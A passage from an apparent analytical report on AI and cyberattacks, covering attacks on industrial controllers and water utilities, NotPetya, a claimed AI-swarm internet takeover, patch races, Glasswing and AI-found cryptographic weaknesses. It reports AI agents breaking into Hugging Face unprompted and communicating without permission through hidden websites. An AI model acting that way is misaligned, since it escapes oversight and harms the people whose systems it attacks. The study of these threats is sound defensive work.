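The experts whom Wilson consulted saw operational technology as the area where the balance between hackers and defenders had shifted most. The clearest evidence from real attackers is a joint warning by five US agencies, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who used AI to write scripts for Siemens controllers and disguised the scripts as monitoring tools. The targets included energy, water, chemical and food companies. The agencies said that AI "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools, and judged that the attackers were probably preparing to cause disruption later.

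*U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that the hackers' activity has so far been mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Writing a program that can change a controller's memory takes a different skill from knowing which change would wreck the machine attached to it, and the agencies' evidence is mostly about the programming.

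The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated industrial lab, where they met every objective in eight scenarios. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen's result is stronger than Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on AISI's "Cooling Tower", although the two tests are not directly comparable.

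Frenos, a company that sells industrial security, tested planning instead. Its researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to piece together the steps of an attack, in 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos did not name any of the models, which makes the differences hard to interpret.

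At 36.2% per attempt, the chance that at least one of five independent plans would be good is about 89%. But the attacker would not know which one. Stuxnet's makers built their replica to find this out, but a criminal group with a downloaded model has no replica. It could try the plans on real plants, but each attempt would risk alerting the operators.

The main gap in the case for this premise is still plant-specific knowledge, because the wiring of a particular pumping station is rarely public. An intruder who steals the engineering drawings could have a model interpret them. Harry Thomas, co-founder of Frenos, also expects attackers who get inside a network to use AI to map it slowly and quietly. So AI probably lowers this barrier a good deal, but nobody has publicly documented an attack in which a model supplied the knowledge to damage a working plant.

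### The water utilities

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted the controllers of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. At least seven states reported similar attacks that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The attackers changed passwords and network addresses, which locked operators out of their equipment.

Some places lost water pressure and others flooded. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warns that a loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Some utilities told customers to boil their water (Lyngaas, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, 2026). Officials found no evidence that the drinking water had become unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target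 Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

According to ES&E Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities*, the attacks did less damage where a controller only monitored a tank than where it ran a pump, and utilities that could switch to manual operation fared better. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* reports that plant teams quickly isolated the affected systems and prevented major risks to public health. Water towers can also help, because customers can draw on the stored water while staff restart a plant.

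The FBI found that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several victims, which may have let the attackers repeat a successful attack on other victims.

Investigators have not publicly shown that AI played any part in the July attacks. The Siemens warning, issued in August, describes AI use in a campaign to prepare for attacks, but it does not establish how the attackers got into the Minnesota systems.

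### The supermarket freezers

In October 2026 hackers tampered with controllers made by Danfoss and others, setting refrigerators and freezers in hundreds of European supermarkets to defrost (Arghire, 2026, *Refrigeration Controller Hack Spoils Food Across European Supermarkets*). The Paris prosecutor put the number of French victims at around 700 (Martin, 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). A second wave on 2 November hit more than 50 shops in Belgium and smaller numbers in Sweden, Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Retailers said the attackers had set freezers to 50°C.

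Nobody had shown by then that AI was involved. Belgium's cybersecurity agency told Martin that it did not yet know, although it was worried about AI-assisted attacks in general. Hackers had carried out similar attacks without the AI agents of 2026. Danfoss had described attacks through its controllers on Russian supermarkets at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, and on 40 shops in Israel. On present evidence, the European attacks therefore fail Meta's "net new" test, unless investigators find that AI made their scale possible.

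Many of the affected controllers were discontinued products that no longer received security updates. Some of the Belgian units needed physical changes as well as new software, so repairs took longer than restoring files from a backup would. The victims lost food, but Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe's fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reports that experts warned similar weaknesses could put hospital equipment at risk. It also reports that hackers had probed the refrigeration systems weeks before the attacks, which gave defenders some chance of noticing.

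The freezer and water campaigns both reached many sites at once, but neither caused an outage long enough to threaten many lives.

### How a power cut kills

In the first hours of a power cut, people who depend on electrical medical equipment at home are most at risk. Others die in falls on dark stairs, in traffic accidents, or because an ambulance comes late. Hospitals switch to generators, which can fail and need more fuel after a few days. Water systems need electricity to pump and treat water, so taps can run dry once the water towers empty. A hospital without water has to cancel operations and move patients.

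The season matters because heating and air conditioning fail too. In winter, people die of cold, or of carbon monoxide poisoning when they run generators or grills indoors. In a heatwave, older people and those with heart or lung disease are in the most danger.

The blackout of August 2003, which began with ordinary faults in Ohio, left New York City without power for up to about a day. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that about 90 more people died in the city during the blackout than would otherwise have been expected, a rise of 28%. Most died from disease rather than accidents, and their relatives and doctors might never have connected the deaths with the blackout.

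New York had about 8 million people, so the blackout killed roughly 11 per million. California's definition requires more than 50 deaths, and at that rate a day-long outage would have to affect more than about 4.4 million people to cause them. The 2015 attack in Ukraine would have killed two or three people at the same rate, even if it had lasted a full day. The rate would differ elsewhere, and it probably rises as an outage goes on, because generators run out of fuel and water towers run dry.

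A very deadly attack would therefore need to cover a large region or last for many days. Damage to equipment that is slow to replace would be the most dangerous. Large grid transformers, for example, are built to order, and a replacement can take a year or more. Safety systems protect such equipment, which makes lasting damage much harder to cause than a brief outage. There is no public evidence that AI has overcome these systems in a working grid.

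### Who would want to do it

Chinese government-linked hackers have already broken into critical infrastructure in the United States. But Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the NSA, argues in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that states know the risks of attacking the country directly. Criminals also have reasons for restraint, because they want to be paid and mass deaths would bring far more determined pursuit.

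War weakens these reasons, because a government that is already being bombed has less to fear from retaliation. The water attacks came five months after the United States and Israel launched a war against Iran. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that Iran-linked groups were the suspects. In a separate warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers, the EPA described wiped configurations and tampering with sensors in several sectors. It is unclear whether the water attackers held back or were unable to do more.

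AI could weaken deterrence by giving the skill to cause a long blackout to groups that fear retaliation less. The Siemens campaign suggests this could happen, but the agencies did not say who was behind it, so a capable state may have been responsible.

### What industrial-security specialists think

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, co-wrote a leading analysis of the 2015 attack in Ukraine. He told Wilson in November 2026 that the threat was less bad than people want to imagine but "worse than most people realise". Like many specialists, he thinks AI leaders' talk of worst cases distracts from the crime and warfare that AI already assists. Dragos sells protection against such attacks, so Lee has a reason to stress the danger but less reason to play down the extreme scenarios.

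His middle position fits the record of 2026, in which attackers disrupted hundreds of sites without causing any known mass deaths, but that could change. Lee (2026) warns in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that state-backed attackers are already mapping physical control loops, the connections through which sensors and controllers run a machine. Attackers need that knowledge to go from locking operators out to damaging equipment.

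Lee thinks that defenders could win but does not expect them to. Many small water utilities, for example, have ageing technology, little money and too few staff, according to Pew Charitable Trusts research described in KPRC AM 950's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026). The FBI wants utilities to remain able to run their systems by hand, but an understaffed utility may struggle to do so at several pumping stations at once.

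## Attacks that spread through shared software

Office computers in hospitals, banks, ports and ministries mostly run the same few operating systems, and their programs share many components, so an attack that works against one organisation may work against thousands. Control systems in power stations differ from one station to another, so saboteurs who want to damage ten stations may have to design ten attacks.

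### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure happens when several parts of a system fail together because of something they share. Suppose a hospital keeps its records on two servers, so that one can take over from the other, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, both servers fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if both run the same program, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that an attacker uses a flaw in it to disable them both, losing both becomes about a hundred times more likely. Adding a third server with the same program would hardly help, because the same attack would disable it too.

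The same reasoning applies to whole organisations. Ambulances can take patients to another hospital when one loses its computers, but not when every hospital in the region loses them on the same day. The few firms that specialise in rebuilding networks also can't help everyone at once.

Flaws in shared software can also be hard to locate. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that records events in programs written in Java. Programmers had built it into so many products that some companies spent weeks finding out which of their systems contained it.

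A shared supplier creates a similar danger, because many programs install their maker's updates automatically. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all those in the world, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. An attacker who controlled such an update could cause similar disruption deliberately.

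### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence spread the NotPetya malware through M.E.Doc, a tax program that many companies in Ukraine used. Its hackers had taken control of the program's update server, so customers' computers installed the malware as if it were a routine update.

The malware then spread through each victim's network without further instructions. It exploited a flaw in Windows using code that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and an unknown group had stolen and published. It also copied passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others. Microsoft had patched the flaw 15 weeks earlier, but the patch did not stop the malware from logging in with stolen passwords, so one unpatched computer could endanger thousands of patched ones. The malware displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their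 files back.

In Ukraine the attack hit banks, ministries, hospitals and the computers that monitored radiation at Chernobyl. The malware spread abroad through the internal networks of the many foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. The drug company Merck, the parcel carrier TNT Express and the food company Mondelez each lost more than $100 million. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Only one copy of the directory that controlled access to its network survived, because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected the machine that held it. A White House assessment put the worldwide cost at more than $10 billion, though published estimates vary widely.

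NotPetya stopped spreading mainly because of its design. It looked for new victims in the networks it had already reached and those directly connected to them, not across the open internet. It also restarted most infected computers within about an hour and left them unusable, so they could no longer infect others. Police seized M.E.Doc's servers a week after the attack, which ended the risk of another malicious update. WannaCry, malware that had used the same stolen exploit a month before NotPetya, spread across the open internet. It slowed sharply once a researcher registered a web address that the malware checked before running.

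Neither program could adapt, so each got no further where its built-in methods failed. An AI agent could look for another way in, which is why some people now expect much worse attacks.

### Amodei's claim about a swarm of agents

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a swarm of agents might be able to seize "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months by building a lasting botnet. He put the cost at perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He was extrapolating from the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In his scenario, humans have lost control of the agents, but the technical steps would be much the same if a hostile user directed them.

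The agents would have to find enough flaws, spread from network to network, stay on the machines they reached, obtain computing power and survive attempts to remove them. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, asked security specialists about the claim, and most of their objections concern the later steps.

The strongest evidence is for AI's ability to find flaws. By the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview could write working exploits for flaws in major browsers and operating systems. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify objects that the internet consists of disparate networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover hard to imagine. No single flaw would open all of them. A swarm of agents could use a different flaw for each kind of system, although finding and testing hundreds of exploits would take far more resources than finding one. Rahul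 Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. NotPetya supports his point about damage, since compromising one small Ukrainian supplier was enough to cost companies around the world billions of dollars.

In one early example of spreading, researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. It could take over an account on the messaging service WeChat, read its private messages and move on to the owner's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. In May 2026, OpenAI agents reportedly targeted RubyGems, a repository of ready-made software packages for programmers. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious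 packages. RubyGems had not confirmed the link by mid-September, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article comparing Amodei's scenario with earlier botnets. Neither case shows agents moving by themselves through many different kinds of network, and the specialists add that AI has not reinvented the tactics defenders already know.

Staying on a hijacked device can be easy, because owners seldom check their cameras or routers. Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and more than 600,000 at its peak, according to 字母榜. Four botnets that the United States, Germany and Canada disrupted in March 2026 had infected more than 3 million. Industry estimates put the number of connected devices at around 20 billion, so those four botnets together had infected roughly one in 7,000. A swarm that had hijacked a bank's cameras would not control the bank, and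 Dhamani asks what "take over" would mean in practice.

The specialists' best objection concerns computing power. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation (not the Robert Lee who runs Dragos), told Sabin that traditional botnets cost little to run once they have hijacked their devices, while an AI swarm also needs models and computing power. A hijacked camera, for example, cannot run a frontier model. If an agent cost $1 an hour, running one around the clock on each of a million machines would cost $24 million a day, which the attackers would have to pay or steal.

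But the attackers may not need an agent on every machine. At the same price, agents could spend ten hours breaking into each of 10,000 networks for $100,000 in total, and ordinary malware could do the copying inside each network. An attacker could also have AI write a worm in advance, which would then spread without a model, as NotPetya did. Lee's objection is therefore strong against an attack that runs an agent on every machine, but weaker against one that combines agents with conventional malware.

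Lee points out that the companies that host commercial models can monitor activity and cut it off. OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were running on its own computers. A swarm running an open-weight model on stolen servers would have no such operator. Police can still seize the servers that control a botnet, as they did in March, but agents might set up new ones. OpenAI's agents had already shown some ability to do this. Franzen reports that they exchanged messages without permission through a dormant German programmers' wiki and at least ten other websites.

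Greg Notch of the security company Expel calls the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complains that its proponents don't show how it would become reality. That is a fair criticism of Amodei's essay, which gives the outcome and the date but few of the steps between. The literal claim of control over the entire internet is hard to defend. The damage figure, hundreds of billions of dollars, is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on that claim. It is dozens of times the damage NotPetya caused, or about as much as all the cyber catastrophes on Johansmeyer's list combined, but a worm that destroyed data at thousands of large companies instead of dozens might do that much damage while leaving most of the internet unaffected. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, which sells software for managing company computers, similarly argues that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine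 speed could cause meaningful disruption.

Amodei published the essay on 12 September 2026, so the period he named runs from March to September 2027. In early December 2026 that period had not begun, and the claim was unresolved. It will be hard to settle even after that period ends, because it is about what a swarm could do, and a year without such an attack would not prove that one was impossible.

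### The race between exploits and patches

Attackers and defenders both use AI, so the outcome depends partly on who is faster. After a software maker discloses a flaw and issues a patch, attackers need time to produce a working exploit, and owners need time to install the patch. Any system still unpatched when the exploit is ready is exposed.

Suppose a million systems have the flaw, and half of the systems that still lack the patch install it every ten days. If attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, 250,000 systems are exposed when they finish. If AI cuts that to one day, 933,000 are exposed. The table gives the number exposed for other exploit-writing times.

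| Time in which half the remaining systems install the patch | Exploit ready after 20 days | After 5 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 250,000 | 707,000 | 933,000 |
| 2 days | 1,000 | 177,000 | 707,000 |
| 12 hours | None | 1,000 | 250,000 |

Only the ratio of the two times matters in this example. If attackers become 20 times faster, defenders must also become 20 times faster to keep the number of exposed systems the same. In practice, some owners never install the patch. If 5% of owners never do, 50,000 systems remain exposed however fast the others patch.

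Attackers have already become much faster, because models can work back from a patch to the flaw it repairs. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah et al., 2025) tested a group of AI agents on the public records of 841 known flaws. Using 2025 models, the agents rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced a working exploit for 51% of the flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each. The test covered flaws with enough public information, so the percentage would be lower for closed products. But at that cost, attackers no longer have to choose carefully which patches to study.

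Defenders also have an advantage, because a software maker that finds a flaw first can write and test a patch before attackers know about it. Once customers update, that flaw is gone for good, while attackers have to keep finding new ones. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Reuters that AI helps attackers but is a more "valuable friend" to defenders, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). She may well be right in the long run about companies that maintain their software. That is less comforting for the next year or two, while old flaws remain and AI is finding them faster than people can fix them.

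More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed an open letter in August. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports their warning that organisations had only months to prepare. The signatories called this period the "defenders' window" and argued that decisive action could make the digital world much more secure, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Many signatories sell AI or security, so they stand to gain if organisations follow the advice.

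### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to lengthen that window by giving defenders its best hacking model first. Under Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 by early June and that Anthropic was admitting more partners. Anthropic also searches open-source software, reports flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain it, and publishes a running count.

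That count has drawn criticism. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, found that by 2 November Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and marked only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had listed nearly 12,000 of the findings since early September, while the number marked as fixed had risen by 15. The trade press article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) then repeated the figure of 217.

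The apparent fix rate for the 37,966 flaws is an underestimate. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, found that maintainers had published fixes for 629 of them, including some whose reports they had never answered. Anthropic had so far reported only 5,087 of the flaws to maintainers, so about one in eight of the reported flaws had a fix. The count also excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products, and those may be the programme's most important results.

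The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic says 94.2% are genuine flaws, but that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, and it counts as genuine both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Anthropic sent 34 reports to curl, a heavily audited program in which Mythos Preview had found little in the spring. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor and had nine left to assess. In another comparison that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Inflated ratings make it harder for volunteers with little time to decide which reports to read first.

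Garrity's argument that the flaws matter little to attackers is weaker. He traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and attackers were known to have exploited two of them. About six would have been exploited at the rate for all vulnerabilities published in 2026, about 1.4%. But Glasswing aims to fix flaws before attackers use them, so the number would also be low if the project were working.

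His figures on duplicates are more worrying. Anthropic had marked only two findings as duplicates in September and more than 1,600 by November. Some of these may be clerical, but Garrity thinks other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. If so, attackers could find them too. They could also steal the unpublished list, which would give them thousands of zero-days if even a tenth of the remaining findings are real and serious.

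Checking and fixing software flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic calls human checking "the rate limiting step", and since October it has sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to open-source projects that asked for them. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how the company also merged Glasswing with another access programme in October to form three tiers of access. Wider access produces more findings, but somebody still has to write and test each patch and persuade customers to install it.

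### The November outages

Installing patches quickly also has risks, which many Americans may have experienced in November 2026. On Thursday the 12th, Microsoft's email service failed for users in more than 70 countries. On Friday, the aviation regulator halted flights nationwide for the longest period since the September 2001 attacks. The following Monday, customers of five large banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and on Tuesday Apple's online services faltered and a classified NSA network went down. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists these failures and the explanations the companies and agencies gave, such as a network upgrade, a router and a software release.

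Many people suspected that an attack had caused the US outages. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the country was "not under systemic attack" and that companies' patching was at times causing short-term disruption (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*). Banks and the NSA also linked the outages to rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*).

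Rapid patching is a plausible but unproven explanation for the outages. The Straits Times wrote on 18 November that the causes were still unclear, though experts and officials thought rapid patching was probably a major factor. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress the same day that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related. Unrelated organisations could still have failed for the same general reason if they were all rushing to patch.

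They certainly had more fixes to install. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If each fix had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something essential, the chance of at least one such failure in a month would be about 6% with 60 fixes and about 70% with 1,200. Microsoft combines many fixes in one update and tests them together, so the true figures will differ, but a company that installs 20 times as many changes with the same number of testers should expect more breakdowns. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, a company that tests clients' defences, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without the full cycle of tests. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials.

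One answer is to patch fewer flaws. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck wants defenders to deal first with the vulnerabilities that matter most, noting that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 disclosed in 2026. If a company could identify that 1.4% in advance, it would need about 16 fixes instead of 1,200. But the list of exploited flaws is complete only after the attacks, and it is less useful now that exploits take little effort to produce, because attackers can try flaws they would once have ignored.

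Another answer is to let software install every patch as soon as it is released. This helps against exploits, but a faulty or poisoned update then reaches every customer before anyone has looked at it. A common compromise is to send an update to a small share of machines and wait a few hours before sending it to the rest. If the CrowdStrike update had gone to 1% of machines first, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The wait adds little risk when attackers need days to write an exploit. If they come to need only hours, defenders will have to choose between risking an attack during the wait and risking a bad update by skipping it.

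### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Almost all software relies on the same few cryptographic methods, which makes them the most widely shared components. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and were not an immediate threat to the public.

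They did not name the affected methods, describe how they found the weaknesses or give the exact dates. They also left out an important detail, which is how much easier an attack had become. Suppose an attacker has to try 2¹²⁸ keys to break a code, and a new discovery reduces this to 2¹⁰⁰. The attack is now about 268 million times easier, but a machine trying a billion billion keys a second would still need about 40,000 years. Cryptographers would rightly call this a serious weakness, even though it would not put anyone's bank account in danger.

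Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA had called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a statement with two other federal bodies it found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both can be true if the danger is large but some way off. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent. Bitcoin still fell sharply that week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the joint statement as part of an effort to calm people down.

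If attackers could break a widely used method of public-key cryptography, they could cause a larger common-mode failure than a flaw in any single program would. Browsers, banks and phones use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys with computers they have never contacted before, and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Attackers who could work out the keys could read traffic between millions of parties who had made no mistake of their own. Forged signatures would let them make malware look like a genuine update from any supplier that used the broken method. If they could also intercept a victim's downloads, they could deliver the malware without breaking into the supplier, whereas NotPetya's makers had to break into M.E.Doc to distribute theirs.

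The damage would also be hard to reverse. Exposed secrets cannot be made secret again, and an intelligence service that has recorded encrypted traffic for years could read the old messages too. Because the flaw would be in the mathematics rather than the code, owners would have to replace the method itself in every device that uses it and in every device those devices communicate with.

A replacement was ready before the weaknesses were disclosed. NIST, the US standards agency, has published post-quantum standards, methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics, and the companies said that the new weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years out to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. The new methods still have to be installed, which may take many years for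 old industrial controllers and medical devices.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to Caputo and colleagues, independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. The companies said it was unrelated to the weaknesses they announced five days later. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks that did not affect systems in use: a significant one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and a new one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data.

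The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), argued that because the world is already replacing its public-key methods, AI that is good at breaking them can expose bad candidate replacements before everyone depends on them. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that these methods rely on, because there would then be nothing safe to switch to.

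While the weaknesses stay secret, outsiders cannot check the companies' reassurance, and owners who do not know which methods are affected cannot tell which systems to convert first. Publishing the methods would give attackers a head start over everyone who has not switched. But other laboratories can already infer from the announcement that there is something to find, and the companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones looking. Keeping the methods secret for a year or so, while firmly and publicly telling owners to switch, seems the better choice, though it does not protect those who ignore the instruction.

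### How open-weight models change the race

Restricting a model gives defenders a lead only until attackers have an equally good model. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on what safeguards its developer adds and how the developer tests them. Users of open-weight models can remove these safeguards. Sabin reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen malicious users switch from Claude to an open model when Claude's safeguards hinder them. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI are adding against new attacks on cryptography won't stop people from switching to open models either.

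If the best open models remain up to a year behind, one that can match Mythos Preview should be available by about April 2027. Repairs are on course to take much longer. In the first seven months, maintainers fixed 629 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software, or about 90 a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 would take about four more years, even with no new reports. To finish by April, maintainers would have to fix flaws about ten times as fast. AI that writes and tests patches could speed up the work, and many of the flaws are minor.

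Open models also help defenders find flaws. Volunteer maintainers and hospitals' software suppliers can use them to search their own code without asking Anthropic for access. In countries whose companies were not invited to join Glasswing, an open model may be the only strong one available. But attackers gain more once a flaw is found, because they can use an exploit as soon as it works, while each hospital remains exposed until it installs the patch.

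## What international declarations say about AI and cyberattacks

Governments began warning jointly about AI and cyberattacks when chatbots could explain how to break into a computer system but rarely do it. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed in a nonbinding declaration that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, and named cybersecurity among their main worries. In February 2026, after state hackers had used an AI agent in a real espionage campaign, roughly three times as many countries signed another nonbinding declaration, this one mostly about development and access.

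### Bletchley, November 2023

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. Its signatories wrote that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The Bletchley Declaration warns of catastrophic harm that is "deliberate or unintentional", which covers both a ransomware gang using an AI model and the agents that broke into Hugging Face without instructions. But it claims only a "potential" for such harm. It gives no probability, date or number of deaths, and doesn't describe what a catastrophic cyberattack would look like. It also doesn't mention armed forces, power grids or hacking by governments. Russia did not sign, but the United States, China and Israel did. Those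 three governments all run capable hacking services, so leaving these subjects out probably made the declaration easier to sign.

The signatories resolved to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop policies in their own countries. They qualified these promises with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The declaration does not require any government to test models, report attacks or refrain from carrying them out.

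ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported at the time that some observers wanted more specifics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, was more positive in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), seeing an international consensus that future systems could do catastrophic harm if developers did not make safety a priority. Both views were right. The consensus was valuable because the United States and China seldom sign the same statement about a security threat, but agreeing that a danger exists did not require them to give anything up.

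### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit, which produced more specific promises from fewer governments. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a separate statement. China took part in the ministers' talks but did not sign.

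The ministers promised to develop shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. The British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, gave help in building biological and chemical weapons as an example. According to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, a model's ability to evade human oversight might also count. The examples did not include cyberattacks, which the Bletchley signatories had listed alongside biotechnology six months earlier. Evasion of oversight might still cover an agent that attacks a company without being told to, but not one that a gang directs at a hospital.

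A shared threshold would have been useful, because lawmakers and companies still use very different ones. Governments had planned to work on proposals before the next summit, in France, but that summit's statement contained no thresholds.

Sixteen companies signed their own pledge in Seoul, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu among the signatories. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit, to state which risks it would consider "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that level.

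This is the only promise in the summit texts that could stop a dangerous model from reaching users. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its own safeguards are adequate. OpenAI can therefore rate a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, as it did with Astra in September 2026, without breaking the promise, as long as it considers its safeguards adequate.

### Paris, February 2025

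The French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and its statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. Signatories wrote about access, jobs, energy use and open technology, and did not mention catastrophe or cyberattacks. They commended the earlier summits for their work on safety, but the only specific risk they pledged to keep addressing was to the integrity of information.

The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports 61 signatories in Paris, including China, India, France, Germany and the African Union. The United States and Britain declined to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The United States gave no formal explanation, but it apparently objected to international rules of any kind. Vice President JD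 Vance warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The statement therefore lacked the support of the country with the most power over frontier AI, since most of the leading AI companies are American.

### New Delhi, February 2026

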